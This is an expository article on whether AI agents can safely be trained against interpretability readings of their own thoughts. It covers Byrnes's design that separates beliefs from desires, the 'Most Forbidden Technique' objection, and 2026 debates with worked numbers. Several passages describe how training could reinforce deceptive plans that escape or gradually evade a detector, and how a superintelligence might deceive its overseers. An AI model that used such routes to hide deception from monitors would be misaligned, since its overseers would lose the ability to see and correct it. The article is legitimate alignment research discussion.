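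Vamplew and colleagues also favour agents that learn good behaviour for other possible goals while pursuing their current one. This would let the robot switch straight to the fast charger, but it resembles the extra policy learning that Byrnes rejected because it would take too many resources. They argue that an agent with a single reward can explain an action only by reporting that it had the highest expected reward, while separate rewards show what the agent gave up and what it gained in return. They accept that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for people to follow, but they expect separate rewards to make it more transparent than a single one would.

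Smith and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, list several unsolved problems. Objectives can combine in exponentially many ways, so adding more may make an agent harder to predict. Designers have to put the objectives on comparable scales, and an agent with conflicting objectives might have an incentive to remove one of them. One commenter, apparently Byrnes, remarked that a complicated rule for combining values could count as a single, more complicated objective. In the commenter's view, separate objectives add only a set of values that people can inspect and weights that they can change while the agent is running. These are the only benefits of vector rewards that bear directly on an audit.

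### The objection to training on thoughts

If an assessor's reading of a plan affects what the agent learns to do, the agent is training on a reading of its own thoughts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes the agent's thoughts more aligned and partly makes its unaligned thoughts harder to detect.

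In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, called training on interpretability techniques the Most Forbidden Technique. His rule is to train an AI only on its output, and not on what an interpretability technique shows about how the AI produced it. People use these techniques to find out whether the AI is misbehaving. If they also train on them, the AI learns to defeat them, and people can no longer see its thinking where they most need to.

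Experiments that trained language models against internal monitors have had mixed results, with some monitors staying accurate and others becoming less reliable.

In early 2026 the dispute centred on Goodfire, an interpretability company that planned to guide training by understanding what a model is learning. Critics feared that AI companies would train on the tools they needed as an independent test. Defenders replied that all training relies on an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only research could show whether internal measures are worse than others.

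### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes answered in February 2026 with *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He quotes Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz and agrees with them about language models, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. He defends a different design, modelled on the brain. People can feel bad when they learn that a friend they can't see or hear is suffering. Byrnes concludes that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs, and that the brain therefore already trains on a reading of its own thoughts. One commenter doubted that the brain has such a system for anything as complicated as caring about another mind.

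In Byrnes's simplified model, the brain keeps beliefs and desires in separate places. If b is the list of activations that represent a plan, the desire for the plan is a weighted sum:

desire = w · b

Prediction errors train the part that produces the activations b, and reward trains only the weights w. Suppose a plan has an activation of 1 for "finishes the task" and 1 for "deceives the user", with weights of 5 and 0. Its score is 5. A detector reads the second activation and lowers the reward, so training changes the second weight to −8 and the score falls to −3. The agent now rejects the plan, but the activation for deception is still 1, so the detector can read it. If reward trained the whole network, the score could also fall because the activation shrank.

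Reward therefore produces no gradient that directly corrupts the reading. But in a correction on 13 February, Byrnes noted that the agent's beliefs may already include two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. If the agent happens to try the second, reward will reinforce it. Reward could also reinforce a plan that only partly escapes the alarm, and the plan could then improve step by step. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same training in a language model, because reward can't directly create an evasive plan that the agent's beliefs don't contain.

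Desires also act indirectly, by affecting what an agent pays attention to and therefore what it learns. Byrnes believes that people often keep an accurate belief while its link to their feelings weakens. His main example is that some autistic adults learned early to avoid overwhelming social reactions, so they can know that someone is angry without having the usual emotional reaction. This is his own interpretation, and he says it may be controversial.

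### What the design requires of a network

The reply works only if reward doesn't train the weights that produce the activations being read. Ordinary agents with shared layers don't meet this condition. In the CoinRun agent, for instance, the policy and value outputs shared most of a network, and reward trained all of it. Byrnes's estimate of the compute such networks need also depends on sharing, because extra outputs add little compute only if they reuse the earlier layers.

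Engineers could keep the shared layers but block reward gradients from reaching them, so that the layers learn only from prediction. Extra outputs would still need little computation, but they would have to rely on features learned for prediction, and the agent might perform worse.

Beliefs and desires are harder to separate in language models, because developers first train the whole network to predict text and then usually adjust the same weights using reward. One commenter on Byrnes's reply suggested gradient routing, a method that confines chosen updates to chosen parts of a network, but noted that a language model may have no distinct set of weights for desires. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a related method that confines potentially dangerous knowledge to modules that developers can switch off. This method separates some knowledge from the rest, not beliefs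 from desires.

The usual way of training language models on reward does avoid part of the problem. If R is the ordinary reward, r the detector's reading and λ the penalty, a simple update follows:

(R − λr) ∇ log π

The reading r only scales the update, so no gradient passes through the detector. The update can still change the activations as a side effect, because the policy π and the activations depend on the same weights.

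### Responses in 2026

The March 2026 essay *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems Will Probably Look Like "Training on Interp"* argues that this difference matters. A commenter on the essay ranks four ways of training on a reading, listed here from least to most favourable.

| Use of the reading | How training could still affect the reading |
|---|---|
| Gradients pass through the detector | By directly changing the activations it reads |
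| The reading is part of the reward | By changing the activations as a side effect |
| The same, but the detector reads a frozen copy of the model | By changing the text that the copy processes |
| The reward trains only the desires, as Byrnes proposes | By reinforcing plans that escape the detector |

The comment rates Byrnes's separation as the most favourable but "quite hard with LLMs".

The essay supports the second method with an example in which a model attempts a task 32 times and an accurate detector flags 16 of the attempts as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. This is a good argument about the start of training, but small errors can grow. Suppose there is one undetected cheat for every 49 honest attempts. If undetected cheating earns more reward than honesty and each update raises its odds by 10%, it becomes more common than honesty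 after 41 updates. The essay concedes that its reasoning probably fails for a superintelligence that is actively trying to defeat the detector.

A commenter proposed comparing the method with using the detector only as a test. Suppose a newly trained model has a 50% chance of being aligned, a 40% chance of being misaligned in a way the detector catches, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and undetected. A company that discards every model it catches and trains another will end up with a misaligned one about 17% of the time (10/60). Suppose instead that training on the detector fixes three quarters of the models it would have caught and teaches the rest to escape it. The share of undetected misaligned models rises to 20%, so the company would have done better to use the detector only as a test. The reply was that a real model has a mixture of good and bad tendencies and doesn't fit neatly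 into one of these groups. The comparison also assumes that the company can afford to keep training new models.

By July, some defenders of training on internals had settled on a narrower rule of keeping some measures out of training and making sure they don't share the blind spots of the measures used in it. For Byrnes's design, that would mean using some thought assessors only for testing, and training those on different examples from the rest.

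No published experiment seems to have tested his proposal in the kind of agent it is meant for. A useful test would need an agent that plans with a world model trained only on prediction, and a task in which deception helps the agent and the experimenters can always recognise it. The experimenters could check whether the assessors used in training still detect deceptive plans as well as the reserved ones do.
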